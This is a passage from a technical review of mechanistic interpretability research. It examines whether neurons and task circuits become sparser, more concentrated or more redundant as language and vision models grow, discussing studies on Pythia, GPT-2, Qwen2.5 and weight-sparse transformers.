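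The objection that a search can assemble a circuit by luck applies more to the scaling result than to the hand-checked circuits. A wider model has more nodes to choose from, so such a search should find smaller circuits in it, which could partly explain why circuits shrank with width. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between widths with a stricter test. The evidence for the string-closing and bracket-counting circuits is stronger, because Gao and colleagues checked them against the full model and, for the brackets, predicted a mistake before the model made it.

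### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a person could describe, in one short rule, when a single weight matters across the training text. They did not use pruning.

Researchers set each weight to zero, one at a time, and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules, written as Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule held. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule did not hold had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to hold at no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere. The researchers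 repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted a weight as interpretable only if it passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense story model by Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

With a single fresh sample instead of ten, the rates were 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones. Much of the dense models' apparent success came from the choice of text. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

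One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. The method found a separate rule for each weight, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A dense neuron in a model of the same width would have 2,048 incoming weights.

This result supports the claim that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, and it does not depend on how circuits are pruned. But most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules cover only nearby tokens, so a weight that depends on the meaning of a passage would count as uninterpretable. A rule also describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. The four models also differ in training text and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width.

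### Sparsity without width and width without sparsity

Applying the limit on nonzero weights during training matters. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines image transformers after pruning had removed up to 90% of their weights, and the circuits did not shrink. They contained 19.8% of the nodes in the dense model and about one percentage point more after 70% of the weights were removed. Removing connections from a finished network does not rearrange how it does the task, at least at these levels, which are far milder than keeping one weight in 1,000.

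Later work has looked for ways to constrain a model during training that use less compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) limited how many features can be active at once and left the weights dense. Before each MLP block, their models rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a large fixed list. The model computes each direction from its index instead of storing it, which saves memory. They trained models of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and estimate that the larger one takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. In tests of how well researchers could find and manipulate individual features, these models matched or beat dense models with sparse autoencoders added afterwards. But limiting active features does not limit the connections between them,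 so circuits in these models could still be large.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide the most direct evidence on width alone. They trained five-layer models on short children's stories and varied the number of neurons per MLP block from 256 to 16,384. In some models, only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons in a block could pass on their output, while in others all of them could. They scored how readable the neurons were by having a language model describe each of 100 random neurons from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new text. Random guessing scores 0.5.

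| Model | Neurons per block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Giving the dense models 32 times as many neurons raised their score by about 0.1, and limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised it by another 0.2. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity and not width. This claim is a little too strong, because they did not score a narrow sparse model, and a limit of 8 active neurons may only work well when there are thousands to choose from. In their fit, going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about as much as making the block 2.3 times wider lowers it, which suggests that extra width can make up for the loss added by sparsity.

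The sparse model's circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 test sentences, 50 neurons or fewer recovered at least 95% of the probability the full model gave to the next word, and the median was 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues set the other neurons to zero, so Drori's criticism may apply here too. They did not publish matching counts for the dense models.

Developers train ordinary language models without a limit on connections or active neurons, so those models resemble the table's dense rows more than its sparse one. With such a limit, extra width is useful because separate parts lower the loss without using up the limited connections or active neurons. Without the limit, the same extra width made individual neurons only slightly easier to describe.

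Some evidence suggests that dense models represent these tasks in similar ways to sparse ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model represents the type of quotation mark in some readable form, but the experiment does not show how many of its neurons produce that signal.

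## Single neurons and features in ordinary language models of different sizes

In an ordinary dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, so counting connections reveals little about how the model does a task. Researchers have instead asked how few neurons they need to look at to tell whether a feature is present. If one neuron is enough in a large model but ten are needed in a small one, the feature is more concentrated in the large model, which is one way its circuits can be cleaner.

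### Probes limited to a few neurons

The main early study is by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, who compared seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest 524,288. Their tool was the sparse probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature from the activity of one MLP block. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, the probe computes

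$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\,a_i, \qquad |S| \le k$$

and predicts that the feature is present when $s$ is above zero. The set $S$ can contain at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues started with 256 neurons, repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights, and retrained the probe each time until one neuron was left.

They tested more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups. Some features describe a whole passage, such as whether it is in French or in Python. Others describe a single token, such as whether it is a verb or in all capitals. Still others describe a pair of tokens, such as "social security", or a person named in the passage, such as whether the person is alive or is a politician.

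The F1 score measures a probe's performance by combining recall and precision. Suppose a neuron is active on 90 of 100 French passages and also on 30 passages in other languages. Its recall is 90%, the share of French passages it detects, and its precision is 75%, because 90 of its 120 detections are correct. F1 is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum, or 0.82 here. Across all models and features, the best single neuron scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.57 for a random one. Eight well-chosen neurons scored about 0.9. Very few neurons therefore contain much of the information about these features, even in the dense models.

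### Which features become more concentrated

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied a lot by type of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew. Features for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and the smallest models had the most concentrated representations of some of the simplest text features.

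Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing processes. The first comes from the quantization hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues, which holds that models learn features in order of how much they reduce the loss, and that larger models learn more of them. Even the smallest Pythia model has learned to represent verbs, so extra size changes little for that feature. Features such as a person's occupation are rarer, and only a larger model has neurons dedicated to them. This fits the theory that models use extra width first for the most useful features that do not yet have dedicated dimensions.

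However, the trend for facts about people may partly reflect how much the models have learned. A small model that has never learned who plays ice hockey cannot have a neuron for hockey players, so a one-neuron probe will fail on it. Comparing probes of different sizes helps to separate differences in learning from differences in concentration. If a 256-neuron probe also does much better on the larger model, the larger model has learned more about the feature. If only the one-neuron probe improves, the larger model has concentrated something that the smaller one already represented.

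The second process is neuron splitting. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 capitalised tokens are abbreviations, 300 are constants and 200 are shouting. In a smaller model, a single neuron for all capitalised tokens could score an F1 of 1. If a larger model had a separate neuron for each category, its best would be the abbreviation neuron, which would make no false detections but miss half the tokens, so it would score 0.67. The probe would need all three neurons to score 1. The larger model would look more diffuse on this test even though each of its neurons had a narrower and more exact role.

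Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single neuron's score for some features falls as models grow. They inferred that a coarse neuron in a small model splits into finer ones in a larger model, but they did not trace any neuron to its successors. They suggest doing this by training probes to predict a coarse neuron's activity from a few finer ones.

A poor one-neuron score can also have other causes. If a feature needs several neurons, they may be polysemantic and represent it jointly in superposition, or each may detect a different part of it. For example, an "athlete" feature could consist of separate neurons for separate sports, and only one of them should be active for each athlete. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed specific to particular kinds of athletes, but these responded to nearly any word about the sport, and the apparent hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for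 Canada.

The larger models also had an advantage unrelated to how they organise features, because the best of 524,288 neurons is more likely to match a feature well by luck than the best of 12,288. If the match between neurons and a feature followed a bell curve, the best neuron in the small model would typically be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best in the large model about 4.6. Luck cannot be the whole explanation, because it would help every feature and the match did not improve for some, but it does make the average trend towards concentration less impressive.

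### Why compound words stay in superposition

Compound words show why a feature may not need to be cleaner in a larger model. "Social security" means something different from the two words separately, so the model has to detect the pair. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to do this almost perfectly when tested against other pairs containing "social" or "security". On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

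The model can still detect the pair by adding up the activations of several of these neurons. In one example, three neurons each respond to "social security" and to other phrases, but they have no other phrases in common. Their total activation is high only when all three respond together, which separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair in the test.

This arrangement does little harm because only one pair of words can end at any given token. In the toy models, superposition is most harmful when several overlapping features are active at once, which never happens here. There are also far too many useful word pairs for each to have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, can probably recognize the names of more people than that, and most names span several tokens. Larger models are therefore likely to keep such features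 in superposition.

The weights also suggest that the early layers have more superposition. Toy networks in superposition have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and the first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models showed this pattern much more than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues caution that something other than superposition could produce the pattern.

### A French neuron that matters less in a larger model

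Neurons that respond to a property of a whole passage look much cleaner. One is active almost only on French text, and another responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Features like these are useful on every token of a passage, and several may be active at once, so it makes sense for each to have its own neuron.

To test what such neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero one at a time. The loss rose clearly on text of the relevant kind and hardly at all on other text. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

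A neuron can therefore respond to only one feature even though the model hardly depends on that neuron. A researcher who looked only at what the neuron responds to would call the larger model's representation clean, but the ablation suggests that other parts of the model do most of what the neuron does.

The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and removing one had an effect 40 times smaller. This is roughly the drop we would expect if the same share of neurons carried the signal in both models and each of those neurons contributed equally. That would match the theory of very wide networks, in which a circuit grows in proportion to the network. However, two data points can't establish such a rule, and the match may be a coincidence.

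The two numbers also may not measure the same thing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does not say that the neuron in the larger model responds to French. The language neurons it shows come from the smallest model, while those from the 6.9-billion-parameter model identify the source of a document. The 0.2% may therefore describe a different feature, perhaps one that matters less for predicting the next token. The fall may also have a cause other than duplicate neurons. A larger model can work out the language again in later layers from the surrounding words, so losing the signal at one point would do less damage.

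A better test would follow one feature through all seven models and ablate neurons in growing groups. If the larger model's loss rises by 8% only after 40 French neurons are ablated, the signal is spread over many copies, but if its loss stays low however many are ablated, the information is available elsewhere. Sparse probes alone cannot find these groups, because a probe that already has one good French neuron gains little from a second. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss redundant neurons, and that finding them all would require removing those already found and searching again.

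Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that track a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive. Ablating them one at a time while the model answered questions about these facts also had very little effect. Either the model had already worked out the fact in an earlier layer and the neurons only reflected it, or other neurons could do the same job.

Later work has made it easier to count the neurons that a task depends on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They traced circuits directly through neurons and found that about 100 were enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are". Repeating this count at several model sizes, with the same faithfulness target, would measure diffuseness more directly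 than the score of the best single neuron does.

### Whether neurons get easier to explain

Probes look for features that researchers have chosen in advance. Another approach is to start from the neurons and count how many can be described. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). In a test similar to the one Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4 describes what a neuron responds to, then predicts the neuron's activity from that description alone. The score reflects how well the prediction matches the actual activity.

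OpenAI reports that its technique for explaining neurons "works poorly for larger models". In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the work, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say that explanation scores fall sharply as models grow, whereas they should rise if extra capacity made neurons cleaner. In the largest version of GPT-2, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

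This is evidence against the simple claim that larger models have more readable neurons, but several things change at once when a model grows. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and larger models have more of them. The explanations are also short, while a neuron in a larger model may follow a more complicated rule or respond to a concept that GPT-4 does not recognise. GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, so a low score may reflect a poor explanation of a readable neuron.

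A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate, either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron responds to all text about the concept in its explanation and to no other text. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity changes how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence did badly.

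Extra width may still help a little. In the five-layer dense models of Korznikov and colleagues, wider blocks made neurons slightly easier to explain. The falling scores at OpenAI come from different models and a different version of the score, but the two results would be consistent if added layers, or the more complex concepts that larger models learn, outweigh the benefit of width.

### The same question in vision models

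Researchers have made larger comparisons with image models, where they can show people what activates a unit (a neuron or a filter). In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave spare capacity as one reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

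Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the example images were natural photographs. They did at least as well on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, as on the newest ones, and their accuracy did not improve with more parameters or more training images.

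The test may be too easy to reveal differences between models. The two new images were originally the most and least activating ones in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and the units people had understood well on the easy version did not reliably score higher than the others. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is less than understanding what it does in general.

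Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants could also answer correctly without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. ViT-B/32 has more than three times as many parameters, so the correction favours the larger model in this pair. Colin and colleagues corrected only two of the nine models, which is too few to show a trend with size.

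In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test by replacing the participants with a program that compares images for similarity, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The program ranked the original nine models much as the participants had. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, and most of the difference came from a group of units that were barely interpretable.

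This correlation is with accuracy, not size. When the team followed a single ResNet-50 through training, the score rose steeply in the first pass over the data, then fell slowly while accuracy kept improving. The number of parameters was constant, so something about learning the task well, not extra capacity, made the units harder to interpret. Larger models usually also perform better, so in comparisons between sizes the effect of accuracy could hide a benefit from extra capacity.

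Within a network, wider layers tended to have more interpretable units, especially among linear layers. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, may make models more interpretable. They add that other properties, such as a layer's position, may vary with its width. Apart from the first and last layers, later layers were generally easier to interpret in these models, whereas OpenAI suspected the opposite in language models. Findings about depth in one kind of model may therefore not carry over to the other.

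Colin and colleagues come closer to varying width alone. Two of their models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are image transformers with the same number of layers but widths of 384 and 768. They tested features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from the last layers, rather than neurons, and asked participants to click where in a new image a feature would be active. On a scale where chance is 50, the narrower model's features scored 80.3 and the wider model's scored 86. When participants described the features in words, their descriptions agreed slightly more often for the wider model but matched the images equally well for both.

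Part of this gain may come from the autoencoders, because the wider model's autoencoder had twice as many features. Training also mattered at least as much as width. Four models the same size as ViT-B, trained on tasks other than labelling images, scored between 71 and 79.7. Doubling the width is therefore not enough to predict which of two differently trained models will have more readable features.

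### Features that languages share

In language models, too, comparing autoencoder features across model sizes is difficult, because the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary. A proportion, such as the share of features that two languages have in common, depends less directly on dictionary size.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model in early 2025, with a smaller model. Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed the answer in the language of the question. Anthropic reports that this sharing increases with scale, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features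 between languages that the smaller model does.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes language-independent circuits as "more prominent" in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model. This finding concerns how much languages share, not how many features or connections an answer requires, so it does not support the claim that larger models have denser circuits, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for it.

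Larger models can share a greater proportion of their features between languages whether their circuits grow or shrink. Suppose a smaller model uses 100 features to answer a question in English and 100 to answer it in French, and 20 of these are the same, for a total of 180. A larger model that also uses 100 for each language but shares 45 needs only 155. Another larger model might use 200 for each language and share 90, for a total of 310. Both larger models share 45% of the features they use for each language, compared with 20% in the smaller one. To support the claim about density, researchers would need to count the features each model uses on the same question, at the same standard of faithfulness.

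Whether the sharing makes circuits cleaner depends on how the tasks are defined. If answering the question in any language is a single task, the larger model's circuit is easier to describe because a common mechanism has replaced some parallel ones. If English and French are separate tasks, their circuits overlap more in the larger model, and a researcher could not remove the French mechanism without damaging the English one. The larger model merges features across languages that a smaller model keeps apart, which is the opposite of the neuron splitting in the capital letters example, where the larger model divides one general feature into several.

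Besides size, training text can also influence how much a model shares representations across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of English and other languages. Shared representations appeared even when no language dominated the training text, but the mixture affected what they looked like. If two models differ in both size and training text, either could therefore explain a difference in how much their languages share.

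## Task circuits in ordinary language models of different sizes

The most direct way to see how a circuit changes with model size is to run the same search for the same task on models of several sizes and compare the results. Early work on large models had the more basic aim of finding a circuit at all. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes their evidence as mixed, because the standard techniques still worked at that size but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. The 1,500-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B followed a year later. Each study covered one large model, so neither could show whether a smaller model has a larger or smaller circuit for the same task.

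### More heads in the same roles

Tigges and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks. Besides the John-and-Mary task, the models had to continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he", complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". They searched for circuits using their 80% performance target and counted the heads and MLP blocks in each.

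Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks. The correlation between parameter count and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for both the John-and-Mary and the verb task, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that heads do not necessarily become more specialized with size, and that in these circuits more heads take on the same roles.

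They also checked whether the models do the John-and-Mary task in the same way. In the fully trained 160M model, they found three steps. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and inhibition heads pass this on. Finally, name movers copy "Mary" to the output while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John". For each step, they measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected types. If all the earlier heads shift the name movers' contribution by 2, and the inhibition heads account for 1.2 of that, the step scores 60%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The main difference was that the larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which detect earlier copies of the current word and are not part of the 160M circuit.

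Neither view of scale fully fits these results. If a wider network can drop the parts that only correct interference, its circuit should shrink, but these circuits grew. The opposing argument correctly predicts extra heads, but one version of it also predicts that larger models add further rules for choosing a name, whereas the same three steps explain most of the effect at every size. The results best fit the idea that networks use spare components to duplicate existing ones. If a small model has three name movers and a large one has twelve running the same algorithm, the larger model is no harder to explain, but a researcher who wants to switch the behaviour off has to find four times as many heads.

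The step scores do not fully rule out extra rules, because heads that fit none of the known types can account for up to half of a step's effect. A count of heads also cannot show whether the heads in a larger model serve fewer other tasks, and most of the role scores measure only how well a head does a given job.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With six models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation stronger than 0.81 about one time in twenty, and only the year task exceeds that. Larger models also have more nodes available, with 54 heads and MLP blocks in the 70M model and 1,056 in the 2.8B model. Across the six models, this total correlates with parameter count at about 0.9, so a search that kept a random tenth of every model's nodes would also find that circuits grow with size. The correlations also measure only how regularly circuits grow, not how much.

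One strength of the averages is that they cover the whole of training. In the 160M model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Circuit size also fluctuated during training, sometimes considerably, with no clear pattern across models or tasks. Comparing two models at a single point in training could easily pick up such a fluctuation.

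### Counting connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted edges instead of nodes in the five smallest Pythia models. They tested the copying task and, on a smaller scale, subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number is closer to the verb than the subject is. On the copying task, the share of edges in the circuit fell from 30.9% in the smallest model to 2.8% in the largest of the five. This table shows the approximate number of edges in each circuit, calculated by multiplying that share by the total number of edges in the model.

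| Model | Edges in the graph | Copying: share kept | Copying: edges kept | Agreement: edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 386 |

The shares seem to support the view that circuits get cleaner with size, except for the jump at the 1B model, which has a small graph. The counts for copying don't consistently support either view. They rise almost ninefold from 70M to 410M, fall by three quarters at 1B and rise again at 1.4B. They follow graph size more closely than parameter count. For subject-verb agreement, however, the count rises at every step, to 13 times its starting value.

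The 410M and 1.4B models differ mainly in width, so comparing them is the best test of what extra width does. The 1.4B model's circuit for copying has 36% fewer edges than the 410M model's, as the argument for cleaner circuits predicts, but its circuit for agreement has almost three times as many.

The drop on copying may be an artifact of the search threshold. The search removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold, which Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model from a fixed series of values. The threshold for the 1.4B model was one step higher than for the 410M model, so the search removed edges more freely. One step changes a circuit's size two- to threefold, so at the 410M model's threshold, the 1.4B model's circuit would probably have had at least 4,500 edges and been the larger of the two.

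Two pairs of models shared a threshold. The copying circuit grew from about 410 edges in the 70M model to 910 in the 1B model, and from about 1,410 in the 160M model to 2,260 in the 1.4B model. The full graph grew at least sevenfold in both pairs, so the larger model's circuit had about twice as many edges but made up a much smaller share of the graph. The 70M model is a poor baseline, however, because it often fails the task.

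Circuits found with the same threshold can still differ in how faithful they are to the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's with KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.24 for the 70M model, between 0.28 and 0.29 for the next two, and about 0.5 for the 1B and 1.4B models. The circuits of the largest models therefore leave out more of what the full model does, and matching the smaller models' faithfulness would take more edges. A threshold can also hide diffuse computation in this way. If a model spreads part of a task over thousands of connections, removing any one of them does almost no harm, so the search can remove most of them and lose that part of the mechanism.

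### What repeated searches find

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran every circuit search three times, using a fresh sample of sentences each time. About 70% of the edges in a copying circuit appeared in all three results in the 70M model, compared with only 21% to 27% in the 1.4B model. Yet a circuit found on one sample worked about as well on another, with its accuracy changing by less than 2% on average.

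The larger the model, the more interchangeable circuits there seem to be, so the size of any one of them understates a larger model's redundancy by more. If two circuits have $n$ edges each, and a fraction $J$ of all the edges in either circuit is in both, then together they contain

$$U = \frac{2n}{1+J}$$

edges. For copying, $J$ was 0.795 in the 70M model and 0.385 in the 1.4B model. Two searches together therefore found about 460 edges in the smaller model and 3,260 in the larger one. A single circuit is 5.5 times larger in the 1.4B model than in the 70M model, but the combined result of two searches is about seven times larger, and a third search would probably widen the gap further.

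Some of the edges that vary between searches could be mistakes, which would make the combined count too high. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on edges that the search had selected for only one group of words, such as rare words. These edges could not do the task at all on their own. But adding them to the edges that appear for every group raised accuracy by 0.12 in the 70M model and by 0.76 in the 1.4B model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by at most 0.03. The variable edges therefore contribute to the task, even though others can replace them.

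The working circuits probably all pass through the same essential heads and differ in the connections around them. When the team removed a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. If the model had a complete spare circuit, it would still have got some answers right. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were in the part of the circuit common to every group of words.

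In another test that supports this picture, they kept only the edges shared by every group of words, which recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. They then restored all the outgoing connections of the same heads and MLP blocks. This raised accuracy by 0.22 in the 70M model and by 0.85 in the 1.4B model, making up for nearly all of the larger model's loss. In the larger model, a stable set of heads and blocks is enough for the task, but the exact connections between them vary from one search to the next. Whether its circuit appears stable or scattered therefore depends on whether one counts heads or connections.

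The search method also affects how fast circuits appear to grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based method that scores every edge once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with their own method, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect. To recover at least half of the model's copying accuracy, the gradient method needed 1.5 times as many edges as theirs in the 70M model, three times as many in the 410M and 1B models, and five times as many in the 1.4B model. One plausible reason is that when several connections can replace one another, each looks unimportant by itself. Some of the growth Tigges and colleagues measured could therefore come from their method becoming less efficient as models grow.

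So the size of a discovered circuit depends on both the mechanism and the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible reasons why results vary: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits do the same job, or the model contains independent pathways. They find direct evidence for the first two. The third fits their data, but they say that confirming it would require ablating several circuits at once. They also warn against pooling models of different sizes, citing the study by Tigges and colleagues as an example. Across their own five models, the size of a circuit as a share of the model correlates at 0.96 with the share of its edges common to every group of words, but within a single model the average correlation is 0.01. The warning matters less for the question of how circuits change with model size, which requires comparing models, but five models are still too few to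 separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of graph size and accuracy.

### How few heads it takes to break a task

Redundancy is easier to measure by removing parts until the model fails the task than by counting the heads in the smallest circuit. If ten heads work in a chain, each depending on the one before, the circuit has ten heads, but removing any one breaks it. If ten heads do the same job and any one is enough, the smallest circuit has one head, but all ten must be removed before the model fails.

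Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many had to be removed before performance on a task fell by 80%. The six models tested were Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The tasks were choosing the name in sentences like the John-and-Mary one, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". To compare sizes fairly, Venkatesh also tested each family on only the facts that all three of its models knew. The last column gives those results.

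| Model | Choosing a name | Repeated sequence | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within the Pythia family, redundancy did not rise steadily with size on either names or facts. On facts, the 160M model lost 80% of its accuracy only after 135 of its 144 heads were removed, so it seems to recall them with almost no help from particular heads. The 6.9B model lost that much after 93 of its 1,024 heads were removed. The number of heads also depends heavily on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested the 6.9B model on all the facts it knew, including harder ones that the smaller models did not know, removing four heads was enough to cause the same loss.

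The sequence task comes closest to a trend, with 22 removals at 1.4B and 28 at 6.9B. The 160M figure is not a usable starting point because that model predicted the next token worse than random guessing would, so it had no ability for removals to break. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the same model copies correctly in more than 90% of cases. The difference may come from the prompts, since theirs repeat five tokens before the model has to continue, while Venkatesh's repeat only one.

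Venkatesh concludes that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. In a standard layer, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory when the model runs. The Qwen2.5 models have 12 to 28 query heads per layer but only two or four sets of keys and values, so six or seven heads share each set. According to Venkatesh, this sharing makes a task depend on a single point that researchers can find and remove. The claim matters in practice because, Venkatesh says, most leading models use this or a similar design. It also conflicts with the common assumption that larger models have denser circuits.

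Part of the difference between the families arises because one ablation removes more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Ablating one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that use it, while one ablation in Pythia disables one head. On the name task, a single Qwen2.5 ablation is therefore comparable to removing six or seven Pythia heads, and the Pythia models failed after losing only two to five. On the sequence task, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 ablated in Pythia-6.9B. The gap remains after this correction only on the facts task, with about seven heads in Qwen2.5 against 50 or more in Pythia.

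The Qwen2.5 ablations may also do general damage. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important heads for both names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer, whose output feeds into every later layer. The 1.5B model has only two sets of values per layer, so removing one disables half of the attention in that layer. Doing so cut the model's accuracy on facts by 97% and, on the name task, made the wrong name more likely than the right one. In Venkatesh's control, ablating a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but such a head is a poor match for one in the first layer. A better control would ablate the other set of values in layer 0, or check whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary text. If it cannot, the ablation has removed a part that the whole model needs, and the result is little evidence of how the model recalls capitals.

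The name task was also easy to disrupt because the models barely preferred the right name to begin with. Pythia-6.9B had an average logit difference of 0.55, which makes the right name about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The average for GPT-2 small was 3.56. A drop of 0.44 from 0.55 counts as 80% damage, and a change that small could come from damage outside the task's own circuit.

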